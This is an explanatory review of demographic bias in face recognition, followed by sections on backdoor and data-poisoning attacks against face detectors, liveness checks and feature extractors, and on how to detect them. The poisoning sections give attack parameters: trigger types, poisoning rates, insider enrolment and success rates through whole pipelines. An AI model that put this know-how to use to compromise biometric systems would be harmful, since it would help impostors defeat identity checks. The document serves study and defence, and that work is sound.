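Gender classification and face recognition can fail independently. A gender classifier assigns faces to built-in categories and can mislabel a woman whom a face recogniser correctly matches to her passport, while a recogniser can confuse two sisters whom a classifier labels correctly. The study is good evidence that commercial face software can work badly for dark-skinned women, but its percentages don't measure how often a police search returns the wrong woman.

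### The case that unbalanced data is the cause

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. The false positive rate for women was two to five times the rate for men.

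Several algorithms from Chinese developers were exceptions, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces, in some cases lower than on white faces. Chinese developers may train on more East Asian faces, and they may also check and tune their products more on them. Either explanation would mean that the high rates in other algorithms come from developers' choices, not from a fixed property of the faces. Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes. They did not see the training data and used the developer's location as a stand-in for it.

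Wang and Deng calculated that East Asia and India accounted for 8% of commonly used training data but 44% of the world's population. They built a balanced alternative, BUPT-Balancedface, with about 7,000 people in each of four groups, which they labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Researchers could then vary the mix of groups and see how accuracy changed.

Kolla and Savadamuthu trained the same architecture on fifteen combinations of these groups and on MS1MV3, a collection of about 5 million photographs that is 76% Caucasian. They tested each model on an equal number of photograph pairs from each group and measured how often it correctly judged whether a pair showed the same person. The table gives six of the sixteen results.

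| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups equally | 94.85% | 94.37% | 96.97% | 95.48% |
| MS1MV3, 76% Caucasian | 96.75% | 96.42% | 99.02% | 97.32% |
| Without African faces | 83.05% | 93.30% | 96.03% | 94.23% |
| Without Caucasian faces | 93.57% | 93.92% | 92.08% | 94.72% |
| Only African faces | 89.83% | 78.75% | 86.77% | 86.15% |
| Only Caucasian faces | 74.50% | 77.73% | 92.38% | 84.33% |

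Leaving a group out of the training data makes a model less accurate for that group. Without African faces in training, the error rate on pairs of African faces rose from about 5% to 17%, while the rate for each of the other three groups rose by about one percentage point. Part of that smaller rise comes from training on a quarter less data.

### What balancing does and fails to do

The first two rows of the table are harder to reconcile with the simple explanation. The balanced model was still most accurate on Caucasian faces, so equal numbers did not give equal accuracy. The unbalanced model was more accurate for all four groups, including Indian people, who made up only 2.6% of its data (roughly 130,000 photographs, against about 300,000 in the balanced set). Much of what a network learns from one group evidently helps it with others, so a larger dataset can give better accuracy for every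 group than a more balanced one.

Kolla and Savadamuthu measured bias by the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups, which was 1.13 percentage points for the balanced model and 1.16 for the unbalanced one. By that measure the two models were almost equally biased, but the balanced model made 1.7 times as many errors on African pairs as on Caucasian pairs, while the unbalanced one made 3.3 times as many. Balancing therefore reduced relative inequality, but in this comparison overall accuracy was two percentage points lower because the balanced training set was only a quarter of the size.

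These accuracy figures also understate the problem, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each group separately, whereas real systems nearly always use one threshold for everyone. Grother and colleagues criticized most academic studies in 2019 for a similar mistake. *DenseFace* (2026) repeats the test with a single threshold, using a model trained with the CosFace loss on the balanced training set. At the threshold where one Caucasian pair in 1,000 gives a false match, the rate is 6.15 in 1,000 for African pairs, 4.01 for Indian pairs and 1.66 for Asian pairs.

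If the scores follow normal distributions, a sixfold difference at that threshold means that pairs of African strangers score about 0.6 standard deviations higher on average than pairs of Caucasian strangers. At a threshold that falsely matches one in a million pairs of Caucasian strangers, the same shift would make false matches about 15 times as common among African pairs. Database searches need thresholds at least that strict, so a model trained on balanced data can look nearly fair in a laboratory test and still have very unequal error rates in a police search.

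*DenseFace* replaces plain cosine similarity with a score that accounts for how densely embeddings are packed, which lowers the three rates to 1.43, 1.03 and 0.88. It resembles the score normalisation that police could apply to their searches, and an operator can likewise add it without retraining any model.

Some unequal racial mixes of training faces give more even accuracy across groups than equal mixes do. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested 89 mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. A set with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group gave more even results than the balanced set, without lowering average accuracy. The most even results came from a set that was 25% African and 75% Asian. They also found that training on African faces alone produced less bias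 than a balanced set, whereas in the table above it produced much more.

The results probably differ because of the size of the training sets. Gwilliam and colleagues kept the total size constant, while Kolla and Savadamuthu's single-group sets were a quarter as large as their balanced one. Neither study closely matches real-world use. The models in the 2021 study averaged about 75% accuracy on a test where guessing gives 50%, and the training mixes may rank differently with stronger models.

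Balancing the count across groups may not help every group equally, partly because some photographs are more useful than others. When Kolla and Savadamuthu scored image quality with separate software, the African training photographs had the highest average and the Asian ones the lowest. The group labels are also crude. Wang and Deng used recorded nationality and a commercial face analysis service to assign each person to one of four groups. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) uses continuous ethnicity labels instead, and balancing the data by these reduced two measures of bias.

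Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, trained six models on sets of 70,000 celebrity photographs, changing the share of men from none to all in steps of 10%. Accuracy for a group fell sharply only when its share approached zero, and increasing its share beyond about 10% of the people brought smaller gains. Models trained on equal numbers of men and women still recognised men better. Accuracy became equal when the training set was about 90% female, partly because accuracy for men had fallen.

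### Changing the network instead

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* that a model's architecture is itself a source of bias. They trained 29 architectures in 355 runs on gender-balanced parts of two celebrity photo datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the model placed closer to it than the right person, which is called the rank. They measured bias as rank disparity, the difference between the average ranks for men and women. Choosing the most accurate model did not reliably give a fair one, because error and disparity were only weakly correlated among models with reasonable accuracy (0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2).

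Software then searched 729 variants of the best design, along with training settings, for both low error and low disparity. On VGGFace2, the winner had a disparity of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the standard design it came from, but its error was slightly higher, at 3.66% compared with 3.56%. A simple classifier could recover gender from the winner's last layers 70% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% for three versions of the standard design.

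The experiment shows that architecture can change bias when the data stay fixed. It does not show that data are unimportant, because the numbers of men and women were equal throughout. Dooley and colleagues also cite evidence that untrained networks with random settings favour the same groups as trained ones, which they read as bias in the architecture. The test photographs could equally be the cause, if pictures of the same man are more alike in hair and background than pictures of the same woman.

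The winning model's overall accuracy is also a concern. It scored 96.6% on LFW, a standard test of face pairs, while *Beyond Real Faces* lists 99.55% for an ordinary network trained on VGGFace2, which implies about a seventh as many errors. The fairest designs from such a search may not be the fairest under a stronger training recipe.

The same study tested a remedy that deliberately mislabels some training photographs of the group the model recognises better. In one model, this cut the disparity on CelebA from 2.18 to 0.03 but raised the error from 3.25% to 5.20%. In another, it tripled the error to 12.3% and more than doubled the disparity. Even when the remedy reduces disparity, it does so mainly by making the system less accurate.

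### Cameras, skin and fingerprints

Training data alone cannot explain a difference in accuracy between groups that changes with how the photographs are taken. In the 2019 NIST test, Black people had the lowest false negative rates of any group in mugshots, which police take with standard lighting and equipment. In border photographs, which officers take quickly, false negatives were higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The test used the same algorithms on both sets of photographs, but the people in them were different and the time between photographs may also have differed, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the way photographs are taken affects error rates.

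A US Department of Homeland Security test isolated the effect better. For *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), Cynthia Cook and colleagues photographed 363 volunteers with eleven commercial camera systems and scored all the pictures with one matching algorithm. They also measured how much light each volunteer's skin reflected. Volunteers with darker skin tended to have slower transactions and lower similarity scores when two pictures of the same person were compared, and reflectance predicted performance better than race did. The size of the effect on accuracy varied between camera systems, which suggests that buyers can reduce it through their choice of equipment.

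Poor exposure mostly explains missed matches, where a system fails to recognise someone. False matches, where it mistakes one person for another, also occur between sharp, well-lit portraits. NIST names under-representation in training data as a possible cause. Earlier work that Kolla and Savadamuthu review found more false matches among African Americans but no clear evidence that dark skin itself was responsible. Better cameras should therefore reduce missed matches more than false matches.

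Fingerprints are a useful comparison with faces because skin colour and lighting affect them much less. In *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition*, Akash Godbole and colleagues (2022) tested two leading matchers on prints from 15,468 people in one database and 1,014 in another, comparing Black and white men and women. The differences between the groups shrank as the matcher's accuracy improved, and the researchers thought a few low-quality prints probably caused the small differences that remained. This fits NIST's finding that the most accurate face algorithms tend to have smaller differences between groups, and it suggests that better capture and matching would help in both technologies.

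### Where things stand in 2025 and 2026

NIST publishes a table of demographic results for each algorithm, last updated in March 2025. It gives the rate at which the algorithm falsely matches good portraits of different people within each of 50 groups, defined by sex, age and region of birth. The threshold is set so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. In that update, one of the best algorithms had a false match rate 358 times as high for older West African women as for middle-aged Eastern European men, so high accuracy has not removed the problem. A handful of errors in the group with the lowest rate can greatly change this ratio, so NIST also reports how widely the rates spread around their average. A few algorithms, including Idemia's, showed no detectable demographic difference in false positives when NIST tested them in searches in 2019.

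Much current research tries to fix the training data with synthetic faces. A generator can produce faces in any demographic mix, without anyone scraping photographs of people who never agreed to it. *Beyond Real Faces* collects results for models trained on real and synthetic faces, all tested on the four groups.

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real) | 97.63% | 97.10% | 98.98% | 97.72% |
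| VariFace (synthetic) | 93.63% | 91.80% | 95.90% | 93.32% |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 88.35% | 86.32% | 94.20% | 89.12% |
| Vec2Face (synthetic) | 84.15% | 85.35% | 90.28% | 87.50% |

Face recognition models trained on VariFace, a synthetic dataset designed to reduce bias, are more accurate for every group than models trained on CASIA-WebFace, and the gap between groups is smaller. However, VariFace has 6 million images, while CASIA-WebFace has half a million, and VariFace has not been released. Models trained on VariFace make 2.7 times as many errors on African faces as models trained on WebFace4M, which has 4 million real photographs. Every model in the review does best on Caucasian faces.

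Synthetic training sets built without regard to bias can make it worse. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* compares a model trained on synthetic faces with one trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photographs of the same size. At a lax threshold that accepts one stranger in ten, the model trained on real photographs recognised between 98.8% and 99.8% of genuine pairs in each of eight groups. The model trained on synthetic faces recognised 82.2% for Asian women and 94.9% for white women. Averaged over five standard tests, the synthetic set scored 93.9% and the real one 94.8%, so a buyer who looked only at the average would have missed the difference. On identical twins, the model trained on synthetic faces did no better than guessing, probably because the generator makes invented people look clearly different from one another, which leaves no relatives in the training set.

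*Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) reports that training on synthetic low-resolution faces raised average accuracy, but inequality in false match rates between groups rose at some resolutions and fell at others. African faces remained the hardest to recognize.

Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt at balance in *SynthFaces*. They trained a generator on about 50,000 embeddings of real faces to produce new embeddings for a specified age, race and gender, and a second model turned these into pictures. Imbalance in the real data still affected the results. The invented people in rare combinations of age and race looked too much alike, and the researchers had to remove many of them.

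They then trained a recogniser on 500,000 of the images. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it missed people in the worst-off racial group 1.10 times as often as people in general, averaged over five standard tests. The ratios for models trained on two other synthetic sets were 1.28 and 1.53. But the recogniser's average accuracy on those tests was about 76%, while models trained on the best synthetic sets of that size score more than 90%.

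The low accuracy also makes the ratio look better. On a test with equal numbers of genuine and false pairs, an accuracy of 76% means that the two error rates add up to at least 48%. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the model therefore misses at least 47.9% of genuine pairs. No group can have a miss rate above 100%, so the worst-off group's ratio cannot exceed 1/0.479, or about 2.1. For a model that missed 90% of genuine pairs overall, the ratio could not exceed 1.11. A developer who chose by this ratio alone would prefer that model to one that recognises 99% of one group and 97% of another.

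## Backdoors planted through poisoned training data

Unbalanced data and wrong labels harm a face recogniser unintentionally, but a person who can add photographs to its training set or change their labels can cause errors on purpose and choose when they appear. The best-studied method is to plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored network is about as accurate as a clean network on ordinary photographs, but when the trigger is present, its output changes in a way the attacker chose. The attacker plants this behaviour before the system goes into use.

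A backdoor is hard to notice because the network stays accurate on inputs without the trigger, so a developer who tests it on ordinary photographs gets normal results. Poisoning that makes a model worse for some people is not a backdoor, because it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Adversarial examples are not backdoors either, because the attacker does not plant the behaviour beforehand. An attacker usually has to compute an adversarial pattern using some network, whereas a trigger can be an ordinary object that the network learned to respond to in training.

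An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing the numbers inside a trained network, but most experiments use poisoned data. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker alters. At a rate of 1%, a set of 5 million photographs contains 50,000 poisoned ones.

The poisoned photographs can have false or true labels. With false labels, the attacker adds the trigger to photographs of many different people and labels them all with one name. The photographs have nothing in common except the trigger, so the network can lower its loss on them only by associating the trigger with that name. With true labels, the attacker adds the trigger only to photographs of one person and keeps the correct name, so anyone who checks faces against names will find nothing wrong. This attack tends to be weaker, though, because the person's face already predicts the name and the network may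 learn little from the trigger.

### Experiments on fixed lists of people

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked a face classifier that assigned every photograph to one of 1,283 people. They assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the network or the rest of its training data and could only add a few pictures to a training set of about 600,000, as an insider on the data team might.

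Adding five noisy copies of one person's photograph to the training data under someone else's name made the classifier give that name to the photograph in all ten runs. Accuracy on clean photographs stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned model. A trigger that worked on anybody's face needed about 50 poisoned photographs to succeed more than 90% of the time. That is less than 0.01% of the 600,000 training photographs, but about a tenth as many as the average person on the list had.

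Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used real objects as triggers. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, with and without each of seven everyday objects on their faces, and adapted existing networks to identify them. With a quarter of the training photographs poisoned, six of the objects made one of the networks name the attacker's chosen person at least 98% of the time, and the network still identified at least 98% of ordinary photographs correctly. The seventh object, worn at the edge of the face, where the networks were less sensitive, succeeded 69% of the time.

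Neither result applies directly to the systems that police forces and border agencies use. A fixed-list classifier has one output for each person and is trained on all of those people, so training can link a trigger directly to a person. A system that compares people who were not in its training data has no such outputs, and an attacker cannot file poisoned photographs under a future victim's name.

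Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoors designed for fixed lists performed poorly once the networks had to compare unseen people. The poisoned networks recognised ordinary faces badly, which fails the accuracy condition, and the trigger linked people reliably only at lax thresholds. The researchers designed a special training loss to make a backdoor work, but an attacker can use it only with control over the training itself.

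### What a poisoned extractor can do

Le Roux and colleagues found that poisoned data alone is enough to plant a backdoor. The most likely reason their result differs from that of Voth and colleagues is that Voth's group reused attacks from classifiers trained on at most 100 people, while Le Roux's group poisoned the extractor's own large training set and used margin losses such as ArcFace.

In one threat model, the attacker poisons the data for one network in the chain and has no other influence on its training. The customer installs the network and enrols its users, including an insider who works with the attacker and wears the trigger while enrolling. Anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the insider's record, so researchers call this an all-to-one attack.

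The attack works because the false labels pull every photograph with the trigger towards one centre. The developer later discards the centre, but the network still places any face with the trigger in that region. If the trigger moves every face to an angle α from the middle of the region, in otherwise unrelated directions, the cosine similarity of two such faces is about cos²α. At 30°, two strangers with the trigger score about 0.75 instead of close to 0. No ordinary user has a template in that region, so the trigger doesn't help an attacker until somebody enrols one there.

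The need for an insider limits the attack. The insider has to enrol with a visible pattern on or near the face, which is easier in an unsupervised phone application than in front of a passport officer. The attackers also gain only the insider's own access rights. But any number of people can use those rights, and the system's log will show a single legitimate user.

### Why matching everyone is harder

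An attacker would prefer a trigger that matches every enrolled person and doesn't require an insider. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to plant such backdoors, either by assigning random names to the photographs containing the trigger or by changing the training loss. None of these backdoors succeeded in more than 15.2% of comparisons, and the highest rates came from the extractors that had trained worst.

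A plausible explanation is that a face with the trigger has only one embedding, which would have to lie close to everybody's template at once. Embeddings of different people are roughly at right angles to one another. If the stored templates were exactly at right angles, the squares of the embedding's cosine similarities with them would add up to at most 1, so it could match at most 1/τ² people at a match threshold of τ. At a threshold of 0.3, that is 11 people, however many the system has enrolled. A poor extractor places different people's embeddings closer together, so one embedding can match more people.

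In most of the extractors poisoned with random names, two people who both wore the trigger matched between 95.5% and 100% of the time. The network probably could not predict the random names, so it placed all the photographs with the trigger together. An attacker who fails to match everyone can therefore still match an insider who also wears the trigger.

Systems that take two photographs and compute the probability that they show the same person are more vulnerable. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) attacked such a system in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*. They replaced one photograph in some training pairs with a picture of the attacker and labelled those pairs as matches. The attacker's own face became the trigger, and new pictures of it also worked.

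The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoning 1% of the pairs gave a success rate above 90% on people who were not in the training data. The geometric limit does not apply because the last layers of this network learn the decision instead of measuring an angle, and they can learn to output a match whenever the attacker's features are present.

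The attacker in that experiment controlled the whole training process, as a company selling a finished model would. The backdoored network was only 94% accurate on clean data. An ordinary face recogniser trained on the same dataset, VGGFace2, makes far fewer errors, so a buyer comparing products might reject the backdoored one as too inaccurate. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the network's design rather than the poisoning.

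### How much poison is enough

Le Roux and colleagues took clean extractors and trained them further on poisoned data. When 5% of the photographs had false labels, the trigger made nearly every pair of strangers match in all five extractor architectures, and accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed. With true labels, they used a poisoning rate of 30%, presumably of the target person's photographs, since an attacker is unlikely to supply 30% of a whole training set. These results depended heavily on the trigger. In one pipeline, a small patch produced a match in 4.1% of comparisons, and a pattern covering much of the face produced one in 97.5%.

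They then lowered the rate of false labels for one extractor and one small patch. The trigger still worked at least 99.5% of the time on seven standard test sets when the rate was 0.05%, but at most 4.2% of the time when it was 0.01%.

The researchers attribute this collapse to forgetting, since the network seems to lose what it had learned about the trigger when there are long gaps between poisoned photographs. The network trained on batches of 1,024 photographs. About 40% of the batches contained at least one poisoned photograph at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, but only about 10% did at 0.01%. If forgetting is the cause, the number of poisoned photographs per batch matters more than the rate, and a developer who trains with larger batches could be vulnerable at lower rates. The researchers did not test rates between 0.01% and 0.05%.

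Even a small percentage of poisoned data can be a conspicuous number of photographs. In a set of 5 million, 0.05% is 2,500, and this attack puts them all under one name. In the version of VGGFace2 that Guo and colleagues used, each person has 363 photographs on average and 843 at most. A developer who counted the photographs per person would notice 2,500, but one who downloaded a collection and started training without checking might not.

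### One poisoned network in a whole system

A trigger that works on the extractor alone may fail in a real system, where the detector must first find the face and the liveness check must accept it. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors into 20 pipelines and ran 15 attack scenarios, with at most one poisoned network at a time. Their test pictures showed 256 people, and the 2,048 pictures of live faces gave about 2.1 million pairs of different people.

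They measured success by the survival rate:

survival rate = detector precision × liveness false acceptance × extractor false acceptance

A trigger is either a patch or a faint pattern spread over the whole face. Detector precision measures how well the detector finds the faces that carry the trigger. Liveness false acceptance is the share of those detected faces that pass as live. Extractor false acceptance is the share of pairs of different people that match, among the faces that passed as live. The rate is the product of these three measures, and for the strongest attack on a detector it is 0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 = 0.934. The table gives this and seven other results for one pipeline.

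| Poisoned network | Trigger | Detected | Passes as live | Matches | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Spread | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector, invented face | Spread | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | Spread | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
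| Extractor, false labels | Spread | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Extractor, false labels | Patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor, true labels | Patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% |

Although the extractor is the network that represents identity, poisoning it was not the most effective attack, because the unpoisoned liveness check stopped about 80% of faces with a patch before they reached it.

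#### Why a poisoned detector can be enough

Face detectors are trained on images labeled with boxes and points instead of names. *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on a detector that computes fifteen numbers for each of 16,800 candidate positions in an image: four for the box, one for its confidence that the box contains a face, and ten for the coordinates of five landmarks. An attacker can target any of these numbers by poisoning the training data.

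In one version of the attack, the poisoned labels teach the detector to report a face wherever the trigger appears. The detector then passes a picture of the trigger to the next networks. If the insider and an accomplice show the same trigger, the extractor compares two pictures of the same thing, so they match about 99% of the time.

In the other version, the labels move the landmarks of any face that carries the trigger, so alignment produces a crooked face. The extractor was trained only on upright faces and places many crooked faces close together, even when they belong to different people. The liveness check was not trained on crooked faces either and often accepts them. The effect depends on the size of the shift. When the spread pattern was fainter, the landmarks moved far less and only 13.1% of pairs matched.

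#### What a poisoned liveness check adds

A poisoned liveness check accepts a printed photograph or replayed video that carries the trigger. When tested without the rest of the system, the two networks accepted at least 99.9% of such spoofs, and their errors on ordinary pictures hardly changed. After the check accepts a spoof, the extractor must still match the face in it to a stored template.

The 82.5% in the table comes from the spread pattern itself, which worked as an adversarial example as well as a trigger. The extractor in that test was clean, yet it matched 89.6% of pairs of strangers whose faces carried the same pattern. Poisoning the extractor raised the figure only to 95.3%, though on live faces instead of spoofs. The patch is better evidence of what poisoning does. A clean extractor matched only 2.9% of strangers who carried a patch, while a poisoned extractor matched 97.8%,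 again on live faces.

The survival rate also understates the danger of a poisoned liveness check, because it counts only matches between different people. An impostor can, without an insider, hold up a photograph of the victim with the trigger patch added, and the extractor will correctly recognise the victim. If the patch did not disturb recognition, it would raise the success rate of this attack from 1.2% to roughly 40%.

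#### How far to trust the survival rates

The formula counts the detector and the liveness check once, although two people have to pass them, because it assumes the insider has already enrolled. If the insider had only one attempt and faced the same checks, the 19.8% for a patch on the extractor would fall to about 4%, while the 93.4% for the detector would fall only to about 89%. Most of these drops disappear if the insider can try repeatedly.

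The published results give the clean liveness check a false rejection rate of 96.0% on genuine live faces without a trigger. That would mean the system turned away almost every honest user, so the figure may instead be the share of live faces that the check accepted. If so, wearing a patch cut acceptance from 96% to about 20%, and a clean liveness check gives some protection by mistaking the patch for a sign of a spoof.

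The survival rate for a patch on the extractor rose from 19.8% to 51.3% when an image quality check was added. An extra filter can only remove faces, so something else in the set-up must have changed. The rates are therefore rough, but the experiment still shows that one poisoned network can be enough for an attack to succeed.

The researchers also tried the attacks with a real camera. Printed triggers for invented faces still worked more than 95% of the time. Triggers that shift landmarks were less reliable, because the detector switched between correct and shifted positions. For a poisoned extractor, they used a small everyday object as the trigger and photographed ten people nine times over two days. Pairs of pictures from the same day matched about 70% of the time, and pairs from different days about 20%. Since people rarely enrol and attack on the same day, 20% is the more realistic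 figure for this trigger. The trigger also failed when a hand covered part of it or its surface was unevenly lit.

An attacker may not need poisoned data. The adversarial pattern that an insider and accomplices wear to fool a clean extractor survived the same pipeline 23.6% of the time, slightly more often than the backdoor with a patch, though the pattern was larger and more conspicuous. An attacker who already has an insider therefore gains little from poisoning the extractor unless the trigger has to be small.

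### Poisoned liveness data with correct labels

The liveness backdoors in that experiment used pictures of spoofs falsely labeled as live, so someone inspecting the training data could notice a photograph of a printed photograph among the live faces. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) avoided this in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* by using a neural network to embed the features of one chosen spoof picture in pictures of live people, with almost no visible change. The altered pictures kept their correct "live" label. Training on them was supposed to make the liveness check accept the chosen spoof and reject others.

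They tested two liveness detection methods on two public collections of videos, one of 165 people and the other of 55.

| Video collection | Detection method | Share of data poisoned | Average error before | Average error after | Chosen spoof accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 people | STDN | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| 165 people | PatchNet | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| 55 people | PatchNet | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

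The researchers' conclusion that the attack succeeds without much effect on overall accuracy holds for PatchNet but not for STDN, whose error rose by half. A developer who knew what error rate to expect would have grounds for suspicion. The poisoning rates are a bigger limitation, because an attacker who can replace half of a company's training pictures practically controls the data set. Le Roux and colleagues needed to poison only 10% when they used false labels, so hiding the poison from a human reviewer seems to require much more poisoned data.

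The spoof chosen for each test was also a picture from the other collection, so the 100% figure applies to one fixed image or clip and does not show that the attacker could swap in a photograph of a different victim.

### People who alter their own photographs

Some people protect themselves from face recognition by altering their photographs before posting them. Fawkes, a free program that academic researchers released in July 2020, makes barely noticeable changes to a picture that move its embedding away from the person's real one. LowKey, a web application from January 2021, works in a similar way. If a company scrapes the altered pictures for a face search engine, a later unaltered photograph from a security camera should fail to match them. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021.

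Researchers usually call it data poisoning when users alter their own pictures to disrupt face recognition, but this is not a backdoor, because the system has no hidden response to a trigger. It usually doesn't affect training either, because the company uses an extractor trained earlier and stores the altered pictures as references. In effect, users are corrupting their own templates.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested both tools on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, a tool altered all of one celebrity's reference photographs, and the system tried to identify that person from unaltered ones. With an older extractor, the system misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users.

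The protection disappeared when the researchers adapted the extractor. They ran other people's photographs through the tools, which anyone can do, and trained the extractor to produce similar embeddings for the altered and original versions of a picture. Its error for protected users was then no higher than for anyone else. They also trained a detector that recognised altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall. A company could use such a detector to discard the altered pictures and keep the rest.

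A company that knows nothing about Fawkes or LowKey can defeat them by waiting for a better extractor. The first version of Fawkes worked only against the extractor that its makers had designed it for. An update in April 2021 caused errors 100% of the time with a newer extractor, but failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces.

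Updating Fawkes doesn't protect old pictures. When a user had altered half their photographs with the first version and half with the second, the recognition error fell to 6% on an extractor that the second version could otherwise defeat completely. A single unaltered picture, perhaps posted by a friend, can also undo much of the protection, because the system needs only one good reference.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that these failures follow from the order of events. A user has to choose an alteration before posting a picture, and cannot change it once someone has copied the picture. The company chooses its extractor afterwards and can apply each new one to every picture it has collected. The alteration therefore has to work against every extractor built while the user's face remains recognisable, perhaps for decades, because the company needs only one that resists it. The researchers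 conclude that there can be no arms race of the usual kind and that people should look to legislation instead.

One objection is that even temporary protection has value, since a person with no earlier photographs online might avoid identification for a year or two. The test conditions also helped the company in some ways, because the pictures were curated and already aligned, and only one person at a time used the tool. But they helped the user too, because the system counted as wrong unless its first guess was correct, whereas police can look through a list of 50 candidates. The researchers also worry that false confidence will lead cautious people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept offline, making them easier to find later.

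The argument from the order of events does not depend on how Fawkes or LowKey work, so it applies to any newer tool that alters pictures before posting. A picture protected in 2021 now has to resist extractors that are five years newer. Techniques for hiding a person's identity in a photograph have also been used in attacks. Iwamatsu and colleagues used one such technique to make their poisoned liveness data.

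### Has anyone poisoned a system in real use?

There appears to be no public report of anyone poisoning the training data of a biometric system in use. All the success rates above come from researchers who poisoned their own models.

Criminals have also defeated face recognition without planting backdoors. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition that caused losses of more than $77 million. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, identifies the victim as the Shanghai tax office. Two people had used the attack since 2018 to get into the tax system and send invoices from a fake company. AVID classes it as an adversarial example at the deployment stage, which does not require access to the training data.

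The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that poisoning has not happened. A 2025 Europol report on attacks against biometric sensors noted that no unified system exists for reporting attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Europol publishes guidance on preventing presentation attacks*. A backdoor would also leave few traces, because the system would log a normal match with a high score, and anyone who investigated might attribute the error to an ordinary false match or a lookalike.

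Europol also cautions against treating laboratory attacks as proof that installed systems are weak. ASIS International's *Bypassing Biometric Screening* quotes a Europol passage saying that most of the vulnerabilities academics report have not left the laboratory. This caution is reasonable for poisoning. The attacker has to reach the training data months or years before the attack, without knowing which products will use it. In most of the attacks above, an insider then has to enrol with the trigger. An attacker who can arrange all this may find it easier to bribe the clerk who approves enrolments.

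## Detecting and removing backdoors

A good score on a standard test does not show that a face recogniser is safe, because a backdoored recogniser need not score worse than a clean one. Le Roux and colleagues compared clean and backdoored extractors on eight collections of ordinary photographs. Every backdoored extractor that had trained properly performed about as well as its clean counterpart, and some did better. One clean extractor rejected 3.7% of genuine pairs, while the same design poisoned with a small patch and false labels rejected 2.4%. One liveness check had an error rate of 2.8% when clean and between 2.0% and 2.2% in three of its four backdoored versions, so a buyer who chose the most accurate version would have chosen a backdoored one.

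Testing a network on more ordinary photographs would not reveal a backdoor, because they do not contain the trigger. Its accuracy score is still useful, because it can expose a poorly made backdoor. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, planted backdoors in copies of a face recogniser called FaceNet and kept only the 29 networks that passed four checks. Two of the checks tested whether the network still recognised the victim and, without the trigger, the impostor, because some networks with good overall accuracy could no longer recognise one of them. A tester could likewise look for people whom a network recognises unusually badly, provided they are in the test set.

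### Filtering the training images

A developer who holds the training images can look for poisoned ones before training. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) describe TrueBiometric, which gives every image to five commercial vision-language models (AI systems that answer written questions about pictures) with the same request to look for stickers, unnatural make-up, digitally inserted accessories and similar oddities. The researchers classified each answer as "clean" or "poisoned" and flagged images with at least three "poisoned" answers.

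The vote was tested on 100 images from each of three collections, two of faces and one of everyday objects. It flagged all 37 poisoned images, but also 5 of 90 clean images in one face collection, 1 of 83 in the other and 2 of 90 in the object collection. With only 37 poisoned images, the true miss rate could be as high as 8%.

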